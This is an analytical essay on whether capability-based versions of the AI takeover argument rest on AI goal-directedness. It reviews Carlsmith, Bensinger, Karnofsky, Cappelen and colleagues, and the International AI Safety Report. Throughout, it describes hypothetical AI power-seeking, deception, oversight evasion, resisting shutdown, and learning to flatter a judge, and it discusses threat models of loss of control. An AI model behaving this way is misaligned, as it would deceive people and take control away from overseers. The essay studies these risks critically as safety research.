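# Do capability-based versions of the AI risk argument rest on goal-directedness?

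## What does the dispute about general intelligence have to do with goals?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over the decisions and resources that determine humanity's future, and people cannot regain that control. The worry is about as old as AI research. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how this could happen. He argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build one better than itself.

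The version that people now defend and attack owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, added two theses about what such a machine would want. With them in place, the classic argument runs:

1. People can build a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field of thought.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake (the orthogonality thesis).
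3. Most final goals are easier to reach with more power, so a capable system has a reason to gain power whatever it is after (instrumental convergence).
4. So a superintelligence whose goals clash with human interests may take control, and humans may be unable to stop it.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any goal. The name comes from geometry, with intelligence and goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph. Bostrom's best-known example is an extremely intelligent machine that cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a search for the best plan can serve any goal. He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system could not have very complicated motives, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent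 for long. A footnote limits the thesis to what is logically possible, so it does not cover which combinations would be easy to build.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that nearly all pairings of intelligence and motive are possible from the claim that all pairings are about equally likely, and argues that a common wording of the first suggests the second. Only the first claim has much support, and it doesn't establish how likely any pairing is. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence* that safety depends on the goals that future systems will actually have, which will reflect their designers and their training.

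Some critics reject even the modest claim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip story as highly unrealistic because it holds that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so intelligence comes with values built in. Bostrom had already answered this argument in 2012. He argued that an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring because it too would have evolved, but an artificial mind has no such history and need not care about any of them. Existing machines also provide some evidence for his view. Dung observes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that in reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward, engineers can pick almost any reward and get a system that is good at collecting it. One system that played a boat-racing game was rewarded for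 points, and it learnt to collect them by steering in circles without ever winning the race. Dung reasonably leaves open whether so many different rewards could also produce the broad skills of a superintelligence.

### The objection to generality

The best-known popular attack targets the first premise. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions behind the expectation of a takeover and answered each with what he called a heresy. Two of these heresies make up the generality objection, the claim that takeover scenarios fail because they need a general intelligence that will not exist or that nobody can define. Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and that humans do not have general-purpose minds, so AIs will not have them either.

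A recent academic version of the objection, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), calls artificial general intelligence a flawed concept. Its co-authors include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and long-standing critic of takeover scenarios. They argue that evolution made humans specialists, and that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. To challenge definitions that claim true generality, they cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no single algorithm does best on every possible problem. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already replied to similar arguments that they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. Brains do not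 solve every possible problem, but they are still extremely general by any ordinary standard.

박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported for a Korean news site that LeCun called AI domination science fiction at a press event in Seoul in October 2026. He said AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule.

Defenders of the risk argument have mostly given up the word "generality" because they found that they did not need it. A system that set out to take power would need to be very good at a few things, such as breaking into computers, persuading people, planning and doing research, but not at poetry or folding laundry. Bales and colleagues write that the argument, despite its vocabulary, does not rely on a unified notion of general intelligence. They suggest "supercapability" as a better label, meaning high ability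 at the various tasks that help in gaining power. Dung does the same in a footnote. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built a version of the argument this way, around what he calls APS systems, which combine advanced capabilities with agentic planning and strategic awareness.

One can also speak of general intelligence without assuming that it is a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* does this by treating it as the ability to reach many goals in many environments. A system with that ability could fail at something obvious and still be formidable.

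The defenders are right on this narrow point, and the proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues supports them. It would replace general intelligence with the idea of a system that can learn to beat humans "at anything important that we can do". That includes hacking and persuasion, so a system that met the new definition would have every ability the restated argument requires. The remaining part of LeCun's case is a forecast about the pace of progress and the limits of present systems, which has to be judged by measurements whether or not the concept of general intelligence is kept.

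### One word, two meanings

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, identify a subtler problem with "intelligence" that bears directly on goals. They reduce the argument to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control (the singularity claim), and any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis). They accept both premises but argue that they are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater in every respect. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to achieve a given goal without asking whether the goal is good. Because the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow, just as "feathers are light" and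 "nothing light is dark" don't imply that no feather is dark.

Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises. Humans can step back from their goals and revise them, sometimes on ethical grounds. For example, a person brought up to count grains of sand might one day question the purpose of doing so. A machine that surpasses humans in every field of thought should be able to do this too, in which case it is no longer true that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence.

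Suppose instead that it is instrumental intelligence. Chess and Go programs already have this to a superhuman degree, but they are harmless because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to recognize that its electricity supply affects its chances of winning, or that its opponent can be frightened. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. The dangerous machine would have to think like the general, and they see no reason why a machine that can think this broadly could not also ask whether winning at chess matters. It seems arbitrary to them that a vastly improved Go program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but could not think that some things matter more than Go.

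They do not conclude that AI is safe. They accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very great damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has long defended the risk argument, replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He denies that instrumental and general intelligence are two different kinds. When the Go program considers its power supply as well as the board, it does so to win at Go, and he cannot think of any part of intelligence that does not serve some goal. On his view, instrumental intelligence is therefore enough for both premises.

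Häggström grants that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and sometimes would, but he doubts that this would change anything. A paperclip machine wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and the standard it has is its present goal. It would therefore ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and the answer is nearly always to keep the goal it has. There are exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to smash every paperclip in sight unless the machine switches goals, and offer to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The machine would then switch because that leads to more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) collected cases of this sort in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. These cases count against a strong reading of the thesis, on which intelligence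 and goals combine freely in every environment, but not against the weaker reading, on which some environment permits each pairing.

Häggström finds an ambiguity in the claim that the Go program cannot have certain thoughts, since having a thought can mean considering it or believing it. The program can consider the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility". It would not come to believe it, because utility for this program means games won, and the sentence is false in that sense. This does not count against the program's intelligence, since being intelligent includes not believing false things.

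This defence mostly answers the charge of equivocation. Müller and Cannon's argument requires that the ability to rethink means brings with it a readiness to revise ends, and their main support is that humans sometimes revise their ends. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history had general intelligence and threatened large parts of humanity without ever examining their ends in this way.

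Häggström names a condition that would defeat his argument. If objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels it to act on them, then the paperclip machine would start acting morally. He calls these three claims together the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts them but gives them some probability above zero, which lowers the risk without removing it. Dung argues that the third claim protects people less than it seems to. Philosophers who tie moral judgement to motivation usually say that someone who calls killing wrong but feels no motivation to avoid it is not making a genuine moral judgement. This only limits what counts as a moral judgement, so a machine could fail to make one and still kill everyone.

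The reply has another weakness, which matters more here. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not move beyond making paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. In the 2021 paper he admits that this is a little circular, since it assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending. He also remarks that humans drift between aims because they have no clear view of their own final goals, "if we even have final goals". His defence therefore applies to a machine that has one fixed goal and knows what it is, but gives no reason to expect that any particular AI system will be like that. Bales and colleagues make much the same point about the classic argument as a whole. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence both presuppose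 that AI systems will have goals and the ability to pursue them, and the engineer Eric Drexler, for one, has argued that people can build advanced AI that does not.

### The locksmith

What a system can do is different from what it would do. Suppose a locksmith can open most of the front doors in her town. Her *capability* is what she can do when she tries and has the right equipment. Her *opportunity* is the access, tools and permissions that let her use that skill, such as the picks in her van or a spare key that a customer left with her. Her *propensity* to burgle a house is how likely she is to do it, in given circumstances, when she could do otherwise. For most locksmiths, that likelihood is close to zero.

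*Goal-directedness* means choosing actions because of the outcomes one expects from them, across varied circumstances. A goal-directed burglar who finds a new lock on the door tries the window, and if there is a dog, he comes back another night with meat to distract it. Someone who rattles every door handle out of habit may also get into a house sometimes, but a new lock stops him because he doesn't look for another way in.

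The town could use a complete list of the locks the locksmith can pick to work out how much she would be able to steal, but not whether she will. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) separates ability from propensity in the same way. One premise of its risk argument is that smarter-than-human systems would be extremely effective at pursuing their goals, and another is that natural pressures would push those systems to seek power at people's expense. Levinstein and Rushing consider only systems that have goals, yet their personal estimate of the chance that an advanced system will seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence is only 25%. A good part of the disagreement about AI risk therefore concerns what we can call the *propensity premise*, the claim that a capable system would use its abilities to gain or keep power against people's intentions.

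Sceptics raise three doubts about whether AI systems will be goal-directed. The systems may lack coherent goals, meaning a stable ranking of outcomes that guides their choices across situations. They may have no drive to dominate, meaning no wish for power or rank for its own sake. And they may not be persistent agents, which hold and pursue the same aim across tasks, sessions or copies. None of these doubts is about general intelligence. When defenders base the argument on specific capabilities instead of general intelligence, do they answer the doubts, or does the argument now depend on AI systems being goal-directed?

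## What do the capability-based versions of the argument say?

Several restatements of the AI risk argument published between 2021 and 2026 describe the dangerous system by its abilities. They differ in how much they say about what the system would be trying to do, and in where they say it.

### Carlsmith's planners

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines the three properties of an APS system as follows:

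- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models are good enough to show roughly what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. The system could work out what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off about as well as a person could, and it uses such answers when it plans.

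Carlsmith states that a collection of smaller systems can meet the capability condition if together they almost fully automate the tasks. The condition does not require AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. He seldom uses the word "intelligence", and when he does he means a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. He is not worried by Kelly's point that intelligence has many dimensions, because the quality of a house does too, and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. He admits that his capability threshold is low enough that some APS systems might not be very threatening, but he has yet to hear of a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

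The argument has six steps, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and will do enormous damage (he suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth).
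5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Agentic planning requires less than one might expect. According to Carlsmith, an agentic planner need not:

- have an explicit objective function, a formula inside the system that scores outcomes;
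- behave like a maximiser of expected utility, which weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total;
- plan in all circumstances, or make it easy for observers to tell when it is planning;
- have objectives that are simple, long-term, constant across circumstances or easy to reduce to a set of intrinsic values;
- be a single unit, since many interacting parts that do not plan in this way could make up a planner;
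- be able to modify itself or keep learning while in use;
- have any particular means of acting on the world, so a system that only answers questions can qualify;
- aim its plans at the outside world, as opposed to the use of its own cognitive resources;
- plan in an ongoing, open-ended way. It may start planning only when someone gives it a task, and have no objectives between tasks.

Carlsmith counts a system as an agentic planner as long as it comes close enough to choosing actions by their expected results that this description predicts its behavior. His main example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo also qualifies, but thermostats and forest fires do not. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board, which is also why Müller and Cannon considered such programs harmless.

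This list protects the definition from two of the sceptics' doubts. A system can be an APS system even if its objectives change from one situation to the next, or if it pursues nothing once its task is over. Carlsmith also does not rely on a drive to dominate, and he sets aside AI systems that value power for its own sake. But the weaker the definition, the more the later steps of the argument have to establish. The locksmith from the previous section fits the definition if she plans each job carefully, even if she thinks no more about locks until the next call. To conclude that she is a danger to the town, one would also have to show that her objectives are flawed in a way that would lead her to seek power.

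Carlsmith considers making the argument without mentioning objectives, by simply describing AI systems that cause catastrophes. Anyone who argues this way would still have to explain why we should expect AI systems to cause them. He thinks instrumental convergence is the strongest explanation, and that the argument is strongest when it assumes that something like agentic planning will develop. He also says confusion about these concepts is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

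### STEM-level AGI

In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked for the case for AI catastrophe as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger's argument concerns "STEM-level AGI", which he defines as AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans do. Such a system might still be bad at physics because, like many clever people, it never learnt any. He chose this threshold because OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 might already count as AGI on some definitions.

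This narrows the concept only a little, because reasoning about all the hard sciences is still a very broad ability, and he expects systems that have it to be good at other things. Anyone who doubts that machines will ever have broad abilities can therefore doubt that they will have this ability.

Bensinger's premises about motive are much blunter than Carlsmith's. Without breakthroughs in alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals that people intend), he expects that STEM-level AGIs won't value human survival for its own sake. He also expects that any such system that understands its situation will want to kill all humans if it can. He supports this second prediction with a separate claim that STEM-level AGIs will, by default, have goals or at least look from the outside as if they do. By this he means that they will choose outputs that competently steer the world toward particular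 states.

Like Carlsmith, he sets a low bar for having a goal. It is enough that a system's outputs depend on their consequences. He contrasts this with the reflexes of the sphex, a digger wasp known for repeating a fixed routine even when this achieves nothing. The system need not be conscious or have a model of itself. It may have several goals, its parts may work toward different ones, and its goals may change over time. A goal may even emerge from the interaction of several systems without belonging to any one of them.

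One of Bensinger's reasons for expecting even this much is that original science is hard. A system doing it has to direct most of its thinking at the few questions that matter, and he infers that it would be hard to make a system that is this strategic about its own thoughts but not about the outside world. This inference is weaker than the observation about science, because a mathematician can be ruthless in choosing which lemma to try next and not care who runs her department. Bensinger knows of no good source that fully captures the case for this claim.

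In an earlier post, he argued without referring to goals that nearly any sequence of actions that pushes the world into a sufficiently hard-to-reach state is dangerous. This puts the danger in the plan, but a plan does no harm until someone or something carries it out, so the argument still has to address what the system would do.

### Karnofsky's two essays

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote separate essays on the ability and the motive of AI systems to overpower humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he argues that they could do so without being superintelligent, because there could be so many of them. He imagines that in about 2036 a company builds an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a remote worker can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from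 a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is about 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

In the essay, Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he puts off explaining why the systems would do this. He thinks their ability to do it is worrying in itself, because few things in the world could end civilisation if they tried. That is a good reason for caution, but we can't infer from it how likely an attempt is.

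The essay supposes that the copies share an aim as well as being hostile, because several hundred million of them are a threat on this scale only if they work together. In one scenario in the appendix, they behave well for a long time while they wait for an opportunity. Both assumptions involve persistent agency, which sceptics doubt.

*Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* tries to supply the motive. Karnofsky uses Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to explain what he means by an aim. In his sense, Deep Blue aims at checkmate without desiring anything, because it works out where each move could lead and favours moves that fit into a plan ending in checkmate. He then imagines an assistant with a web browser and limited access to a bank account, whose user asks it to buy a great TV for a great price. It could compare shops, but it could also deceive a seller or exploit a security flaw, without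 malice, if doing so helped its plan. He says he does not expect AI systems to have dominance drives.

Karnofsky assumes that developers train AI systems by trial and error, rewarding good results without knowing how the system gets them, and that they take no specific measures against the problems he describes. He also assumes that they keep pushing for more autonomous, creative and ambitious systems, because a company with a more aggressive AI will outsell its rivals. He thinks this pressure favours doing whatever it takes to get a result over repeating a procedure, so he models the resulting systems as having aims.

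Training by trial and error can also produce the wrong aims. If a human judge with a mistaken belief about history marks down an AI's correct answer, the judge rewards the system for saying what the judge will accept. Across many such cases, saying what the judge will accept earns better marks than honesty. Karnofsky argues that if a system ends up with an unintended, ambitious aim, controlling the world would help it succeed. The assistant buying a TV has a small aim that could end with the purchase. Karnofsky bases the larger and more dangerous aims on an assumption about what developers will push for, which is a claim about people and markets.

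### Two premises

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "extremely powerful" they mean having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. They consider a timescale of a few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of meaningful human choice as destruction. They answer the objection that intelligence may not be a single quantity partly by arguing that superintelligence may be unnecessary, since millions of human-level AIs in control of much of the economy and many weapons could be enough.

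The paper defines power by capability, so only its claim that powerful systems will destroy humanity involves assumptions about their motives. It describes four "survival stories", or ways the argument could fail. AI might never become powerful enough, because the science is too hard (technical plateau) or because people ban the research (cultural plateau). Or it might become powerful without destroying humanity, because its goals give it no reason to (alignment) or because people can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have a reason (oversight).

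Alignment in this sense requires only that AI systems lack the goal of destroying humanity, including as a means to something else. They would not have to be good or obedient. A system interested only in obscure mathematics might qualify. So would a system with no goals at all, a possibility that Cappelen and colleagues mention in a footnote and credit to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Their two-premise argument therefore accommodates doubts that AI systems will have goals, but they say little to answer those doubts.

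Most of Cappelen and colleagues' case against the alignment story assumes that AI systems will have goals and argues that these will conflict with human goals. Companies want AI workers that promote the company's success over long periods, and companies are in conflict with one another. Resources are also scarce, and AI systems may resist human control. Systems indifferent to humans would not solve the problem for long, because if one left Earth, its developers would go back to work on one they could use. Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that the usual way of shaping a model's behaviour, in which people choose between pairs of its answers, will be enough for much more powerful systems.

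In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects that conflict need not lead to destruction. Nation-states have long-term goals and come into conflict too, but this alone is not a strong reason to think that they will destroy humanity. Instrumental convergence does not show that conflict would lead to destruction either, because a goal can make some power useful even when the drawbacks of seeking more outweigh the benefits. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it does not follow that he should always seek more. Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues need the stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is the system's best way to achieve its goals overall, even if humanity is destroyed as a result.

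In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to both points and say that the exact force of instrumental convergence arguments is still under investigation. They respond that states deter one another only when their strength is roughly comparable, and that they never claimed to prove that alignment will fail. They also suggest strengthening the argument by assuming that people will constantly replace, exploit and frustrate AI systems, which would make those systems more likely to turn on people. This version separates three questions about motive that the original premise about destruction combined in a single conditional: how likely a system is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen.

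### The International AI Safety Report

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. It discusses loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. The discussion is about *active* loss of control, in which a system undermines human control. *Passive* loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer exercise control, could happen even if the systems had no goals.

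Bengio and colleagues say that active loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity, the same three things that the locksmith example kept apart. Their table of relevant capabilities does not include general intelligence. It lists:

- agentic capabilities, including acting autonomously, carrying out plans and achieving goals despite obstacles;
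- deception;
- theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe and what moves them;
- situational awareness, the ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it;
- oversight evasion;
- persuasion;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to create or maintain copies or variants of itself.

According to a note, the definitions refer only to observable outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about consciousness. The table defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs, and oversight evasion as behaviours that circumvent or disable monitoring. Because these definitions describe what a system does, a system that could deceive people but never did would not meet the definition of deception.

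Bengio and colleagues state that having the relevant capabilities is not sufficient for loss of control, and they consider separately whether AI systems would use them. They say a system might do so because a person directs it to undermine control or because it is misaligned. Their summary describes misaligned systems as having goals that conflict with people's intentions, but the main text defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with those intentions, which a system could have without any goals.

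One of their examples shows why the difference matters. Researchers trained an agent in a game where a coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It may have learnt the wrong goal, or only a route.

### Where planning fits

| Restatement | Capability it names | Assumption about goals | Explicit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power | Systems plan in pursuit of objectives, and problems with those objectives lead some to seek power | Yes, in the definition and in separate steps |
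| Bensinger | Human-level reasoning about the hard sciences | Systems steer the world toward particular states by default | Yes, as a separate claim |
| *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | Human-level intellectual work by a vast number of copies | The copies share the aim of overthrowing humanity | Yes, but only as a supposition |
| *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* | Automating scientific and technological progress | Training produces ambitious aims that nobody intended | Yes, with an argument |
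| Cappelen and colleagues | Whatever it takes to threaten humanity's survival | Systems have goals that lead them to destroy humanity | Partly: the premise leaves it unstated, and the discussion of alignment brings it out |
| Bengio and colleagues | Seven capabilities relevant to loss of control | Systems have a propensity to use them harmfully | Yes, as a separate factor |

Carlsmith lists agentic planning beside advanced capability and strategic awareness, but unlike them it is not purely an ability. His definition requires the system to make and carry out plans *in pursuit of objectives*. He explicitly excludes a system that can write an excellent business plan on request but does not write it to promote its own objectives. Two systems could therefore be equally good at planning even though only one is an agentic planner. The "agentic capabilities" in the table by Bengio and colleagues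 are closer to a true ability, since they are defined as a capacity to achieve goals, without specifying whose.

Anyone who accepts that APS systems will exist has accepted a weak form of goal-directedness, but can still reject the propensity premise, because a system can pursue an objective without seeking power against people's intentions.

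## Do these versions still need a premise about what the system would do?

An active takeover by AI systems requires capability, opportunity and propensity, the three conditions distinguished in the locksmith example. It also requires that correction fail, either because people do not notice in time or because they notice but cannot stop the takeover.

The probability of a takeover is then a product of four factors:

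P(takeover) = P(C) × P(O | C) × P(S | C, O) × P(F | C, O, S)

C, O and F stand for capability, opportunity and failure of correction. S means that some systems seek power, and the vertical bar means "given". The factors are conditional because they affect one another. A company gives more access to a system that does better work, and a system that is good at persuasion or hacking can get access that nobody meant to give it.

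If the probability of S is zero, the product is zero, however large the other factors are. Even if the locksmith had a key to every house in town and there were no police, she would steal nothing if she had no inclination to.

Harm is also easier to correct when a system has no propensity to seek power. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Similarly, AI systems that don't seek power could do a lot of harm, but only with the power they already have, and they wouldn't resist when people stepped in. Flawed objectives alone are therefore not enough for a takeover. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. People in the other town could freeze, but the system doesn't try to acquire more computers or keep the engineers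 away from the off switch.

Layered safeguards depend on propensity in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "defence-in-depth", the use of several independent layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. If three independent safeguards each miss one accident in ten, all three will miss the same accident only once in a thousand. But a system that looks for gaps can make the safeguards fail together, and then multiplying their failure rates no longer gives the chance that all three fail.

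The propensity premise is weaker than "AI will want to take over". Carlsmith's argument requires only that some deployed systems meet some situations in which they seek power. Even a very low propensity does not rule out attempts. If a system sought power in one task out of a million, it would make about a thousand attempts in a billion tasks. Most would presumably be small and clumsy, so this is a long way from a takeover.

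Most of Carlsmith's doubt is about the steps after APS systems become possible. In 2021 he gave a 65% chance that building them would be possible and affordable by 2070, and about a 5% chance that all six steps of his argument would hold. This implies about an 8% chance that the other five steps would all hold if the first did. A year later he raised the 5% estimate to more than 10%.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, similarly claim that an AI system needs three things together to pose the dangers they have in mind: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions a system can take) and goal-directedness. They call these the three "pillars of agency". A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Bengio and colleagues infer that eliminating any one pillar would "mitigate most categories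 of loss-of-control risk".

This wording is oddly cautious, because if the danger needs all three, removing one should do more than mitigate it. But they also say that agency comes in degrees, so a designer may only be able to reduce one of the three, and for this reason their own proposal restricts two. They think that losing control of AI agents could lead to human extinction, yet they still say that intelligence without goal-directedness would not be enough.

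### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate what the argument can gain from being restated in terms of capabilities. They leave out opportunity and failure of correction, on the assumption that these are the same for both versions of the argument.

Suppose a sceptic gives a 0.1 chance that anyone will build a generally intelligent system, and a 0.5 chance that such a system would have goals that lead it to seek power. The classic argument then has a probability of 0.05. Now suppose a defender drops generality and claims only that someone will build a system with the dangerous capabilities, and the sceptic gives this a 0.8 chance.

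The result now depends on why the sceptic accepted 0.5 for the goals. If the reasons apply equally to the new system, the figure stays at 0.5. If they were reasons to expect goals in a *general* intelligence, the sceptic may lower it to, say, 0.05.

| Argument | Chance that the system exists | Chance that it has power-seeking goals | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Restated, if the case for goals stands without generality | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
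| Restated, if the case for goals depended on generality | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

In the last row, the restatement makes the capability premise more probable but the conclusion slightly less probable. With these numbers, the conclusion's probability stays the same if the chance of power-seeking goals drops to 0.0625, an eighth of its original value. It rises the full eightfold only if the evidence for power-seeking goals never depended on the system's generality.

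To seek power as a means to another goal, a system needs a broad enough picture of the world to see that power would help. Müller and Cannon's chess program lacks such a picture. Carlsmith's requirement of strategic awareness therefore restores some of the breadth that the word "general" used to cover. He also thinks that narrower systems would be safer. An APS system that excelled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems to him much less dangerous than a broader one and about as useful for curing cancer.

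Other evidence comes from narrow systems. OpenAI trained two teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world, and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The agents learnt to take control of movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place, which shows that a narrow system can learn to acquire resources when doing so helps it win. The experiment is weaker evidence about systems whose developers are trying to prevent such behaviour, because nobody was penalising it here. Carlsmith adds that it isn't clear how much these agents planned.

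### Does capability bring agency with it?

The worked example treats capability and goals as separate quantities. A defender can reply that the capabilities require goals, because anything that can run a company or a military campaign must already be pursuing aims. If so, a sceptic who grants the capabilities has also granted most of the propensity.

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect capable systems to be strategically aware planners, and puts most weight on usefulness. Planning with a model of the world is a good way to get a particular result in a complicated, unfamiliar setting that allows little trial and error. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning an election are tasks of this kind. Even a system that only answers questions may do better if it plans what information to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

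Available techniques may also give developers a reason to build planners, even for tasks that do not need them. It may be cheaper to build one system that learns new tasks quickly than to automate tasks one by one, and the best way to build that system may be to train planners in rich simulated environments. Similarly, if flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though customers would pay just as much for fireproof ones.

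His remaining reason is that planning may appear as a by-product of sophistication. If planning helps a system predict text, training it on prediction could lead it to plan internally. Its designers might not expect this, and might be unable to tell that it had happened.

Carlsmith also says this might be wrong, because people have often inferred that an AI system will need an ability for a task from the fact that humans use it, and he thinks the track record of such inferences is quite poor. AI systems learnt to play the strategy game StarCraft and to write complex code, which might have seemed to require high-level planning, but when he wrote it was unclear whether they planned at all. The same reasoning would lead one to expect sophisticated foresight in squirrels, because they bury nuts for the winter. He says he would be substantially comforted if planners turned out not to be uniquely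 useful.

Events since 2021 have strengthened the argument from usefulness. At that time, existing systems mostly lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both, and he could still count that as a reason for doubt. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the leading companies had turned to building generalist agents, meant to plan and act on their own across almost every task people do. So there is clearly demand for planners. But customers are paying for a system that plans how to do the task they give it, and this demand gives developers no reason to want one that seeks power its customers didn't intend it to have.

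A planner can also be made of several systems. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's work with one system that generates business plans, another that predicts what each plan would earn, another that predicts whether a panel of human judges would call it legal and ethical, and another that divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together they plan strategically toward making the company rich, though none of them is trying to do that.

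Both sides can use this example. The defender can say that a collection of narrow tools may amount to a planner, so insisting that each tool is narrow doesn't help. The sceptic can point out that people designed this combination for a purpose and could put a person in charge of any step. Carlsmith agrees that this might be a useful check, but he expects pressure to remove the person as the machines get faster.

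Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI could have the most valuable capabilities without agency. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. Its world model would generate theories that explain the available data and assign each theory a probability. Its inference machine would take a question and a possible answer and return the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the competing theories. It would not remember its interactions with the world from one query to the next, and it would have no persistent goals. They argue that such a system could generate scientific hypotheses and help design experiments to test them.

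They take seriously the possibility that agency could re-emerge. A system that developers trained to maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions might improve that accuracy by making the world more predictable. Even an honest predictor could have a choice of forecasts if more than one would come true once people heard it, as can happen when a forecast about an election affects the vote. They propose training the system on fixed data that its outputs cannot influence, and giving every question a single correct probability so that the system has no forecasts to choose between.

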